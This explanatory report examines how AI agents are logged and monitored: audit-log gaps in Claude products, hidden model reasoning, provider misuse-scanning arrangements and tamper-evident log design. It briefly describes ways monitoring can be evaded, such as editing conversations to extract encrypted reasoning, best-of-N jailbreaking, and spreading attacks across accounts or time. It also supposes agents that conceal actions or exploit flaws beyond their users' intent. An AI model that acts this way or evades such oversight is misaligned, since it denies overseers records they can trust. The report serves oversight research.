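Cowork is a good test of whether customer demand leads a firm to add logging after it releases a product. Anthropic released the first preview on 12 January 2026 and the general version on 9 April, according to its *Release notes*. In late March, according to Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, Cowork was on by default, though administrators could switch it off. Its activity did not appear in the audit logs, the Compliance API or data exports, and the conversation history stayed on each user's computer. Anthropic told organisations that needed audit trails, "do not enable Cowork for regulated workloads."

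Syracuse University, a potential customer, reviewed the product's security in *Claude Cowork* and called the missing logs the most critical concern. Without them, the university would have had no central way to see which files Cowork opened or what it did with them, so it could not have properly investigated an incident.

The gap closed in August, when the Compliance API began to return Cowork's cloud sessions on 3 August and sessions on users' computers on 11 August. Both left beta on 26 August. Anthropic acknowledged in *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* that this "closes a gap" and mentioned audits and collecting legal evidence as uses.

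Claude Code's transcripts, like Cowork's, came late. Anthropic announced the Compliance API on the same day that it added Claude Code, its coding agent, to business plans (*Claude Code and new admin controls for business plans*, 2025), but Claude Code's transcripts didn't reach the API until almost a year later.

| Claude product | First release | Transcripts in the Compliance API | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
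| Claude Code, on business plans | 20 August 2025 | 11 August 2026 | Almost 12 months |
| Claude for Excel, wider beta | 24 November 2025 | 26 August 2026, in beta | 9 months |
| Cowork on the desktop | 12 January 2026, preview | 11 August 2026, in beta | 7 months |
| Cowork on web and mobile | 7 July 2026 | 3 August 2026, in beta | 4 weeks |

The last delay is much shorter, and business customers may have waited even less because individual subscribers got that version first. This could mean the company has learned to build the log alongside the product, but it is only one case. Claude Code sessions that run in Anthropic's cloud were still missing from the interface in November.

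Its competitors have also added records after release. OpenAI introduced Codex usage logs in December 2025, about seven months after launching Codex. Microsoft's retention policies did not consistently cover every Copilot app until 17 June 2026, according to itelio's *Retention support expanded to all supported Microsoft Copilot apps*, which reproduces Microsoft's notice to customers.

These dates support the idea that demand from regulated buyers strengthens logging. Anthropic's *Audit Claude Platform activity with the Compliance API* (2026) gives the needs of financial, healthcare and legal organisations as the reason for a similar extension. That is marketing, so it is weak evidence of what drove the decision, but the features match what those customers would need. A developer fixing bugs would probably not want six years of transcripts in a format suited to lawyers.

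The early version of Cowork also gives a rough idea of what a provider records before those demands take effect. Users had a history on their own computers, and administrators could stream telemetry (data about how software is running) through OpenTelemetry. According to Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*, the telemetry included tool calls, files read or changed, and whether each action was approved by a person or automatically. Anthropic advised customers, then and later, that the telemetry did not replace audit logging.

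But demand for audit logs did not hold back the release. Anthropic switched an unlogged agent on by default for business customers and left regulated ones to switch it off. Technical difficulty probably didn't cause the delay in adding logs, since the transcripts come from requests that Anthropic's servers were already receiving. If this pattern continues, the newest agents, whose faults people understand least, will usually be the least well recorded.

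### Reasoning that customers can't read

Customers see far less of the model's reasoning than of its actions. TechTarget advised security chiefs to log "model reasoning", but firms using the leading commercial models can't obtain the original text. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. Customers can request a summary written by a different model. Otherwise, most recent Claude models return an empty field. The transcripts in the Compliance API include neither the reasoning nor the summary.

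Similarly, Google's Gemini models return only the final answer by default, and customers can request summaries of the reasoning, as Google's *Gemini thinking* explains. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* also describes reasoning that users can see only as summaries.

Anthropic now shares less of its models' reasoning by default. Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models return a summary of their reasoning unless the customer declines it, while Opus 4.7 and later models return one only if the customer asks. The company says the main benefit of omitting the summary is speed. Omitting it is reasonable for an application that never shows reasoning to its users, but a firm that accepts the default has no reasoning to save.

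Providers withhold the original reasoning partly for commercial reasons. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Willison quotes OpenAI's explanation from 2024, when it released its first reasoning model. OpenAI had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought. It also did not want to show users an "unaligned" chain of thought, meaning reasoning it had not trained to follow its rules. Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping rivals from training their own models on the reasoning, and he was unhappy with the decision.

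Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company encrypts Claude's reasoning to prevent distillation, which is the training of one model on another's outputs. According to the company, distillers copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. They had also got around the encryption by editing the earlier part of a conversation so that Claude would decrypt and print its reasoning. For its newest models, Anthropic now checks whether anyone has changed the conversation before it accepts reasoning sent back to it.

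Another safety argument for hiding the reasoning, apart from the one about safeguards, is that hidden reasoning may be more candid. If customers read every line, a provider would be tempted to train the model to write reasoning that looks good, and its own staff could then learn less from it. This helps the provider, but the bank that has to explain a payment gets at best a summary it can't check against the original.

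Customers often receive the full text of a model's reasoning, but encrypted so that they can't read it. Cryptography Engineering's *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) describes how providers send an encrypted copy of the raw reasoning to the customer's application, which is supposed to return it with the next request so the model can continue its earlier reasoning. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* describes a similar encrypted record of Gemini's reasoning. A bank could archive these copies, and since Anthropic's servers decrypt them in normal use, Anthropic could presumably decrypt one for a serious investigation, if it agreed to cooperate and still had the right key months later.

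Hidden reasoning is the clearest example in these products of commercial interests limiting observability. Regulated buyers want to explain what an agent did, but providers have so far kept its reasoning hidden to protect a valuable product.

### What a firm ends up with

A firm that buys a product with good logging can still have poor records, depending on when it switches logging on, which content it captures, how soon it deletes the records, and whether employees use the accounts that the log covers. Suppose two banks have the same Claude licence. The first switches on the Compliance API before anyone uses an agent and keeps transcripts for six years. The second switches it on three months late and deletes content after 30 days. If a customer disputes an action four months after an agent took it, the first bank can read the tool call, while the second has at most a record of some events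 without their content.

Both banks could truthfully tell a survey that they log their agents' activity. A more useful survey question would be whether they could reconstruct a particular action from several months ago, and whether they had ever tried. Product documentation doesn't show how many firms resemble each bank, but the defaults it describes suggest what records a firm will have if nobody changes the settings. With Microsoft's defaults, the firm has six months of entries if auditing is on. With OpenAI's, it has a month of logs, and with Anthropic's, it may have no agent transcripts from employees' computers.

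Regulation can also shorten the record. Anthropic applies one retention period to a whole organisation. In its lesson's example, a payments team requires a shorter period than other departments want, so everyone gets the shorter one. A reviewer then has to copy anything the company must keep into a separate archive before the system deletes it. Since spring 2026, Microsoft has let administrators set a separate retention period for AI conversations, which its *Separate Retention policies for Copilots and AI Apps* (2026) presents partly as a way to delete them faster.

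The lesson also stresses that someone has to read what the firm keeps, because "a record no one reviews isn't actually a control". Anthropic advises regulated firms to have the Compliance API on. If a firm has no review process and plans none, Anthropic suggests leaving the API off and writing down what would change that decision. The advice is consistent, since unread transcripts are a privacy risk with little immediate benefit. But if a problem came to light a year later, the firm would have no transcripts to go back to.

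### Where the demand doesn't reach

The most obvious gap is employees' use of tools their employer hasn't approved. Anthropic captures sessions on an employee's computer only while the employee is signed in to the firm's Enterprise account, so work done through a personal account doesn't appear in the firm's transcripts. Microsoft partly fills this gap with retention policies that can cover some outside services, which it says include the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. It charges extra, based on use, for audit logs of other companies' AI applications.

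Small and unregulated firms often buy plans with weaker records. OpenAI restricts its Compliance Platform to Enterprise and Edu customers, and Anthropic restricts agent transcripts to Enterprise. Businesses on Anthropic's cheaper Team plan can use Cowork and stream its telemetry, but Anthropic doesn't regard the telemetry as an audit log. So a small accountancy firm could have weaker records of an agent with access to hundreds of clients' finances than a bank would have of an agent that books meeting rooms.

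What the Compliance API records also depends on how a firm accesses the model. Claude Code sessions do not appear in the Compliance API if a developer signs in with an API key from Anthropic's developer console or runs the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Those platforms have their own logging tools, but the firm has to set them up and combine the results. An administrator who checks only the Compliance API could easily mistake the missing sessions for inactivity.

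Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, let the operator decide what to record. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that whoever runs gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, can see its raw reasoning, while users of the models OpenAI hosts cannot. A bank that ran such a model on its own computers could record the prompts, the tool calls and the full reasoning. But it would have to build or buy the logging itself, and an operator with no auditor to satisfy could choose to record nothing.

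AI companies' internal use of agents is another case where no customer asks for logs, but the companies may still keep good ones. OpenAI (2026) reported in May that it requires employees using Codex to sign in through the company's ChatGPT workspace so that their activity reaches its compliance logs. It also exports prompts, approval decisions and tool results. When security software on a computer raises an alert about Codex, another AI agent reads these logs and helps the security team decide whether the behaviour was expected, a harmless mistake or something serious.

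OpenAI's reason is that ordinary security logs show that a file changed or a program started, but not why. This kind of internal demand could produce good records without outside pressure. But the process OpenAI describes starts with an alert, so if an agent does nothing the security software considers unusual, its logs might never be read this way. A bank can refuse to buy an agent that lacks a proper audit log, as Syracuse's reviewers had reason to do, but outside buyers have no such leverage over a model that a company is still using only internally.

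## Whether customers have pushed for more or less record-keeping

In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring some business customers to let it keep records of how they used its most powerful models. Many of the customers who objected were in banking, healthcare and law, industries that also ask for audit logs. The dispute is a good test of whether commercial pressure favors more or less record-keeping, because the buyers, the provider and its main rival all had to say what records they wanted and who should hold them.

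### Two predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to spread gradually and to stay under human control. They use "control" to include auditing, monitoring and limits on access, as well as the ability to switch a system off. Many of these methods come from older fields such as computer security. They argue that firms have commercial reasons to want such controls, because a poorly controlled AI system will make too many expensive mistakes to be worth using. They point to self-driving cars, where the companies with better safety records have tended to do better in the market. They don't think commercial incentives are always enough, and they look to regulation where the harm falls on people other than the customer.

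*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) predicts that competition will reduce human oversight. Checking an AI system's work takes time and money, which become harder to justify as the system improves. A firm that keeps people involved in every decision then loses ground to a rival that doesn't. Each firm gives up a little oversight for sensible reasons, and overall oversight declines without anyone choosing that outcome.

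If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, business customers should ask for fuller records and favour providers that supply them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a provider that insists on more oversight than its rivals should lose customers or back down. But their argument is mainly about human decisions, and a log doesn't slow an agent down the way a request for approval does. Competition could therefore lead companies to keep the logs but stop having people read them.

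### The June rule

Before June, a business could ask Anthropic for zero data retention, which meant Anthropic stored none of the business's prompts or outputs. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the arrangement covers customers who connect their own software to Claude, with a separate version for Claude Code. It doesn't cover Claude Enterprise's ordinary chat interface.

Where zero data retention applies, the Compliance API does not capture agent sessions from employees' computers, so a bank that chose zero retention to protect its customers' privacy would have to record those sessions itself.

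On 9 June Anthropic ended the option for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* set a 30-day retention period for prompts and outputs on every platform that offered these models. The same period would apply to later models of similar ability, while existing terms still applied to older and weaker models.

Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. A filter that checks each request without keeping a record can't link the attempts. Espionage and extortion campaigns pose the same problem on a larger scale, because each step can look like ordinary technical work.

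Under the rule, Anthropic's staff could not normally read the stored conversations. If an automated system flagged one, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. The company deleted the rest after 30 days, except what it was legally required to keep.

### What regulated customers objected to

Anthropic says most customers understood the case for keeping data, but many regulated ones could not easily use the models if their data was kept. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists practical reasons. A company that lets a new supplier store sensitive data may have to notify all its own customers, amend contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and auditing. Rules also limit who may see some material, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports. Anthropic's reviewers lack the clearance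 that a bank's own investigators have for this work.

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that storing the data would violate the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). That is probably too strong, since the GDPR allows a supplier to hold personal data for a limited time under a suitable contract. But a bank would have to justify the extra copy, and its lawyers could reasonably prefer not to.

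Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* concluded that customers had objected to who did the reviewing, not to review itself. Anthropic similarly reported that its customers already monitor employees for misconduct and wanted help extending this to agents. Both accounts rely on statements from Anthropic and its chosen partners, but they fit the product that came out of the talks, which kept the monitoring and removed Anthropic's reviewers.

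Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic wrote that its data-logging rule would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". This is very close to the competitive pressure described in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Anthropic expected to be at a disadvantage because of it.

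### How the two companies converged

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) promised to keep offering zero data retention and previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for misuse across related requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. It noted that some rival deployments had required customers to hand over sensitive content.

OpenAI nevertheless accepted Anthropic's technical argument. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. OpenAI's existing checks for zero-retention customers examined each conversation separately and could miss the connection.

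Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. More than 100 customers had helped to design it, including eight members of a group that represents the security chiefs of the largest US banks. That much consultation must have begun well before OpenAI's announcement, so OpenAI's preview can't have been the main cause. The main cause was probably the customers' objections, although OpenAI already offered zero data retention, which would have given them more bargaining power.

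While customers waited for the new system, Anthropic let eligible ones use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and later Fable 5.2, with zero data retention. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, this applies only to their internal business applications, and Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw it. Filters still checked each request as it arrived, but because of commercial need Anthropic had suspended, for these customers, the stored record it had called essential for the same class of models in August.

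Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta on 23 November, after private tests with Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that eligible customers can use it directly or through Amazon's and Google's clouds, and that Microsoft's will follow. In early December, Anthropic's documentation listed it as one of three data arrangements, along with the older zero data retention and one for US health data.

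A Russian news report, *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), dates the start of OpenAI's Private Safety Processing to September. By late November, OpenAI's developer documentation listed it as available to approved customers who set up their own storage. Both companies' systems existed as products by December, but neither company has published how many customers use its system, so outsiders could not tell how much traffic they covered.

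### What happens to one request

Suppose the fictional bank moves its refund agent to Fable 5.2 under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The bank first supplies an encryption key and a storage area in its own Amazon or Google cloud account. When the agent sends Claude a request, the usual filters check it and Claude answers. Anthropic's system then writes an encrypted safety record of the exchange to the bank's storage and deletes its temporary copy.

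The 30-day requirement still applies, but the bank now holds the data. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which makes occasional 15-minute scans of the stored records. The software looks for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for stolen login credentials. It also looks for agents that exceed their users' intentions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into a database.

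If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates an alert called a Safety Case. According to Abdullahi in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, the alert contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, but no prompts or responses. Anthropic receives the alert and some metadata, but its staff can't open the conversations. The bank's security team investigates and reports back.

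Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the safety records can include prompts, responses and the model's reasoning, in a protected format that the customer's team cannot read directly. Anthropic hides Claude's reasoning elsewhere to stop rivals copying it, which is a likely reason for sealing it here. To investigate an alert, the bank would probably need its own readable log of the same session. With only the sealed records, it might know which transcript was suspicious but little else.

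Private Safety Processing, a similar arrangement, lets the customer keep the content on its own systems or leave it on OpenAI's systems, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated software examines related requests together. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against an account. A customer who thinks OpenAI has misjudged legitimate work can share the content in an appeal.

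These designs hide the content from the provider's staff more than from its software, which must read the records to scan them. OpenAI is testing another product, Private Inference, that would hide prompts and answers from the company even while the model processes them. It runs the model in isolated hardware, and in late November it was available only to a closed group of customers. Any monitor that needed to read the content would have to run inside that hardware too.

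| Arrangement | Who stores the content | Who can read it | What the provider's staff learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | Only the customer, if it keeps its own log | The customer | Results of checks on single requests |
| Anthropic's June rule | Anthropic or the cloud provider, for 30 days | Approved Anthropic reviewers, if flagged | Content of flagged conversations |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, for 30 days, in sealed form | Scanning software | An alert and metadata |
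| Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys | Scanning software and the customer | Category and severity of an alert |

### Exceptions on both sides

OpenAI offers zero data retention but reserves the right, in its documentation, to withdraw it from particular customers for a given model. Under one form of this exception, OpenAI would store the customer's content in encrypted form, and no person would review it unless the law required it. Under another, which OpenAI can impose to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff may read content that automated systems have flagged. OpenAI can therefore examine a suspicious customer's records, but only from the time it gives notice, because it did not store the earlier content.

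Anthropic's arrangement excludes some features that matter a great deal to agents, including files that a customer uploads for repeated use, a feature that connects Claude to outside tools, and code that an agent runs on Anthropic's servers. Each feature has its own retention policy. For example, Anthropic may keep data from tool calls made from that code for up to 30 days. The company warns customers not to rely on its software to block such features. A bank whose agent used them could leave data with Anthropic every day while believing that the company stored nothing.

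### A record for the buyer or for the provider

A bank keeps an audit log for itself and its regulators, while a provider keeps safety records to look for misuse of its model. Buyers have much less reason to want the provider's records, so a bank can demand detailed transcripts for itself and zero data retention by the provider in the same contract without contradiction.

In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia describes Private Safety Processing as misuse detection that protects privacy, not as a forensic record for the business. Gogia argues that zero data retention shifts the work of investigation to the customer. A large bank can do this work, but a smaller firm may receive an alert about a possible break-in and have nobody qualified to look into it.

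The customer may also be the wrong party to run the investigation. A security team member who stole the credentials, for example, might be the one who closes the Safety Case. Under the June rule, an Anthropic reviewer could have read the conversation and disagreed with the closure. Now Anthropic relies largely on the customer's report, although it can still see that its software raised an alert and act against the account.

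### What gets lost between customers

Anthropic's main argument in June was about patterns, which can extend across several customers. An attacker with stolen credentials from five companies could run a fifth of an operation through each company's account. Software scanning one company's storage would have access to only that fifth. Anthropic might receive five alerts of the same category and suspect a link, but it could not compare the conversations to confirm it. If each fifth looked harmless, Anthropic would receive no alerts.

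The loss could be greater when the model itself is at fault. The same Claude model works for thousands of organisations, so if it had a rare tendency to conceal something, each organisation would see only a few cases. Suppose a model concealed something once in 100,000 tasks. A bank that gave it 50,000 tasks a year would see one case every two years on average and might well dismiss it as a glitch. Across a billion tasks there would be 10,000 cases, enough for a provider to recognise a trait of the model if it could examine them together.

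This loss is limited. Even under the June rule, Anthropic's reviewers could read only flagged conversations, so they would usually have missed any kind of concealment that the software didn't recognise. Providers can also study individual subscribers' conversations, which they still store, and can test their models directly. But subscribers rarely give a model access to payment systems or hospital records, where a hidden fault would do the most harm.

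Help Net Security's September article notes that Anthropic has not disclosed how long a stretch of activity its software examines in each scan. If the stretch is a week, an attacker could spread the steps over a month. Anthropic says it stores data because detection takes "a meaningful period of time", but it has not argued publicly that 30 days is enough. If an attacker waits longer than that between steps, the safety records of the earlier steps will be gone, though the customer's own log may still have them.

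### How the predictions fare

Customers' behaviour regarding their own records fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction fairly well. The largest banks spent months working out how to monitor agents, and Wells Fargo's security chief welcomed an arrangement in which Anthropic runs the detection while the bank keeps its logs. But these large buyers were self-selected and were negotiating for access to a model they wanted. Smaller customers with less to lose might have been content with no records.

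Kulveit and colleagues' prediction fits what happened to the provider's access. Anthropic imposed a safeguard that its main rival did not, expected to lose business over it, and changed it within three months. Competition ended human review of the records, at least for customers who have moved to the new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. These customers must still keep 30 days of records and let software scan them. That is more record-keeping than in May, when a customer with zero data retention left no stored record that anyone could use to connect its requests.

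Anthropic's concern about misuse led to the extra monitoring, and customers then bargained over its form. The monitoring is therefore weak evidence that compliance demand alone produces records a provider can examine. Without the June rule, regulated buyers would probably have kept asking for zero data retention, and OpenAI might have had less reason to offer anything more.

### Storage, privacy and lawsuits

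The cost of storage alone is unlikely to be a serious obstacle. Anthropic charges nothing for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but customers pay their cloud provider to store and move the data. Jon Turow, who leads the safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that these fees would be "immaterial" next to customers' other cloud bills. Turow has a product to promote, but arithmetic supports his claim. A million one-megabyte transcripts take up a terabyte, which ordinary cloud storage can hold for a few hundred dollars a year. Software that makes logs searchable costs much more, and people to read them cost more still, so a firm that wants to save money will probably cut the reading first.

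Privacy law discourages full traces more directly. The GDPR limits how long organisations may keep personal data and requires them to collect no more of it than they need for a given purpose. A bank can easily justify keeping an entry showing that refunds-agent-07 paid £240, but a trace with the customer's entire file is harder to justify, particularly if the bank keeps it for years in case someone later suspects the agent. Unfortunately, investigating an evasive agent depends on material that seemed irrelevant at the time, which the bank is supposed to discard under a rule against unnecessary data.

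Lawsuits give firms another reason to delete records. In US civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through discovery. A company must preserve evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, but before then it can generally delete records on a routine schedule unless another rule requires it to keep them. Its lawyers may prefer to delete them sooner, since a transcript that shows the agent was not at fault in one case could embarrass the company in another.

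The *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI showed customers that a court can override a provider's promise to delete data. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had asked it to erase. OpenAI told business customers with zero data retention that the order did not affect them, because there was nothing to preserve. The order ended that September.

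Liability can also give companies a reason to keep records. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a company doesn't disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective. The company can try to rebut this, but that would be difficult without a log. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would matter more to the maker of a hospital agent than to a bank whose agent sent a refund to the wrong person.

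Insurers could turn this general interest in evidence into specific requirements, as they have in computer security, where many ask about a firm's protections before offering cover. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, instead links insurance to an audit against its own standard, which includes keeping logs of a system's activity. An exclusion gives a firm no new reason to keep logs beyond its wish to avoid an uninsured loss. Audited cover would give it one, but the market for such cover is young. Insurers also mainly need records that show what caused a claim, and if an agent did harm that nobody noticed, there would be no claim.

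### The Consolidated Audit Trail as a test

Agent logging is too new to show whether firms will tolerate an expensive requirement for ten or twenty years. The Consolidated Audit Trail, the central database of US stock and options orders, has a longer history. The SEC ordered its creation in 2012, two years after a "flash crash" in which share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Regulators had needed months to work out why. Brokers began reporting to the database in 2020. By 2025 its budget was around $250 million a year, several times the forecast made when the SEC approved the plan in 2016.

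Opponents attacked the database over cost and privacy. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report most individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth, because hackers could have stolen them. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's funding arrangement for the database, which had allowed the exchanges to pass all the costs on to brokers. The database kept operating after both decisions, and the SEC's November 2026 proposal to take it over would leave its contents largely unchanged.

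The SEC removed personal details but kept the record of orders and a code for each customer, derived from a tax number. Regulators can still see that one person traded through several brokers, and can ask a broker for the name. AI providers have no equivalent for the conversations in their customers' storage. A similar code for suspicious accounts, tools or sequences of actions might let providers recognise the same pattern at several banks without reading anyone's prompts, although it would work only for patterns someone had thought to encode.

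A costly logging mandate can evidently last, but the Consolidated Audit Trail had advantages that agent logs mostly lack. A regulator wanted it for its own investigations, the law required every broker to contribute, and no firm could gain a competitive edge by leaving. The EU's logging duties for high-risk AI come closest to this, but lawmakers postponed them before they took effect. If concerns about cost and privacy lead to similar cuts in agents' records, the entries showing which tool an agent used and when will probably outlast the prompts and outputs. Those entries would be enough to trace a disputed refund, but an investigator would need the missing prompts and outputs if an agent had disguised a payment as routine.

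## What a log can prove in principle

An investigator who opens the fictional bank's log months after a disputed refund first needs to know whether the entries are still the ones the gateway wrote. Cryptography can answer that almost completely, with little overhead. It is less useful for checking whether the gateway recorded everything the agent did, and it can't establish why the agent did it.

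### A chain of three entries

Most designs start from a hash chain. A hash, or fingerprint, changes if even one character of the content does, and nobody knows a practical way to find other content that produces the same one. In a hash chain, the program computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

h_i = H(r_i, h_(i-1))

Here r_i is the text of entry i, H is the hash function, and h_i is the fingerprint stored with the entry. The first entry has no predecessor, so the program uses a fixed starting value. The chain for the £240 refund might look like this, with invented fingerprints of four characters instead of the usual 64.

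| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Its own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:14:02, read file of customer 88213 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:14:09, paid £240 to account ending 4471 | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | 10:14:11, marked case 5520 "refunded" | a94b | 03f8 |

If someone later changes "£240" to "£24", an auditor who recomputes the second fingerprint from the altered text gets a different result, say 5d20 instead of a94b. Replacing a94b with 5d20 doesn't hide the change, because the third fingerprint was computed from a94b and would no longer match.

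A hash chain alone gives little protection against someone who controls the whole file, because computing the hashes requires no secret. Designers therefore add a secret key, a copy held elsewhere, or both.

### Keys and copies out of the agent's reach

With a digital signature, the gateway signs each entry using a private key, and anyone can check the signature using the matching public key. The signature's value as evidence depends on who holds the private key. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposed a log format to the IETF that requires hash chaining and makes signatures optional, with the agent holding the signing key. Such a signature helps show which agent an entry came from, but it is not evidence that the entry is true, because the agent can sign a false entry with the same key.

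*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that keeps the keys and the log on a different machine from the agent. Operators can also copy the latest fingerprint to outside storage that doesn't permit changes. One fingerprint is enough because it depends on every entry before it. If the bank had given 03f8 to its auditor on the day of the refund, no altered version of the three entries would match.

The outside copy matters most when the bank itself is under suspicion. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log that an organisation runs within its own systems may reveal tampering, but its readers still have to trust the organisation.

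An intruder might also take over the logging machine and get its key. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, which Schneier and Kelsey published in the late 1990s, describes a way to limit the damage. After each entry, the machine replaces its key with a hash of that key and destroys the old one. Nobody can reverse a hash, so an intruder who arrives at 10:14:10 finds the key for the third entry but not the keys for the first two. A trusted machine elsewhere has the first key, so it can compute the later ones and check every entry.

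Cryptographers call this property forward integrity. *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001) formally defines this kind of security, proves that certain constructions achieve it, and applies them to logs on machines that intruders have broken into.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that no method protects entries written after the takeover, because the machine will then write whatever the intruder wants. They also noted that cryptography can reveal a deletion, but preventing one requires storage that physically can be written only once. And a logging machine with a fast, reliable connection to a trusted one, they added, can simply send each entry there as it writes it. A bank's gateway nearly always has such a connection, so this is probably the best solution for the refund agent. Changing keys are more useful for an agent on a laptop that spends hours offline.

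Chained logs seem to conflict with the duty to delete personal data, since removing an entry breaks the chain. The system in *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting the details separately. When the retention period ends, it erases them but keeps the fingerprints and the decision. An auditor or investigator could then still confirm that the bank allowed a payment at 10:14:09, but could no longer read the amount or the recipient.

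### What recent systems measured

*Agent Flight Recorder* tested these techniques one layer at a time. The full system chains the entries, combines every hundred into one fingerprint, and publishes that fingerprint on a public blockchain. The researchers tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The chain alone revealed edits and deletions at every position except the last entry, which had no successor to expose the change. Combining entries into batches revealed changes there too. Only the published fingerprints revealed a fork, a second version of the log that is internally consistent but differs from the one another reader saw.

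The full system added little overhead. It took a median of 48 microseconds per entry, compared with 20 for a plain log, and each entry grew from 272 to 512 bytes. Publishing the fingerprints for 100,000 entries would cost about $2.30 on a cheap blockchain. The perfect detection rates follow from the mathematics once the entries are in the chain, so the tests show only that the software implements the mathematics correctly. Entries remain exposed to tampering until the system publishes the next fingerprint, which would take up to 100 seconds for an agent that acts once a second.

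*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) tested a similar system, which rejected all three kinds of tampering tried. The paper also surveyed the official documentation of eleven popular agent-tracing tools in June 2026 and found that none made its stored traces tamper-evident. Developers buy these tools to fix faults and have little reason to suspect anyone of rewriting the traces. Still, the finding weakens the idea that commerce produces trustworthy records by itself, because some rules on payment cards and securities require protection from alteration, and publishing the fingerprints costs about two cents per thousand entries at Agent Flight Recorder's prices.

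### Missing entries

A tamper-evident log can show that nobody removed an entry after the system wrote it. But an action that never reached the recorder leaves no gap in the log, because there was no entry to remove. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* borrows a distinction from accounting, where auditors test separately whether recorded events occurred and whether every event was recorded. A perfect chain of signed entries helps with the first test but does almost nothing for the second.

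A log can pass a tampering check and still be incomplete. In ten test scenarios, NovaFabric captured every model call and tool call that the researcher expected, but only about 65% of all the evidence the scenarios should have produced, because it doesn't yet record some categories of event. The missing evidence would not have triggered a tampering alarm. Agent Flight Recorder lists completeness as an explicit non-goal, because it has no record to protect when an action bypasses its gateway.

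*HANSARD* (2026) proposes a partial remedy. It places independent recorders, called witnesses, at the five points where an agent calls a model, calls a tool, messages another agent, writes to its memory or delegates a task. Each witness numbers the events that pass it, so an auditor who finds events 41 and 43 knows that 42 is missing. The witnesses hold their keys in isolated hardware, and the content they record can't influence them. The design exposes some omissions, but only on channels that a witness covers. The bank would still have to establish that its agent had no other way to act, which depends more on access controls and network design than on logging.

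### False entries and permitted actions

A signature can be valid even when the signed statement is false. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that whoever holds NovaFabric's signing key could sign a false record, and that no later check would detect it. So the security of the key and the accuracy of the program that fills in the entry both matter as much as the chain.

An entry can also be accurate but contain too little detail to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (2026) measures coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, separately from fidelity, which is whether the record keeps enough detail to reconstruct each action. A log that shows a database query ran but omits the query and its result would score well on coverage and badly on fidelity. Vendors who advertise that they log every action usually mean coverage.

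It is harder still for a log to prove that an action served its proper purpose. The entry "payment accepted, allowed, under £500 limit" may be complete and true even if the customer was never owed anything. An access control can check whether refunds-agent-07 may pay £240, but not whether the customer is owed the money. The same difficulty arises when each action is acceptable but the total isn't. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, identifies "aggregation bounds", roughly limits on what a series of permitted actions may add up to, as one of the main unsolved problems.

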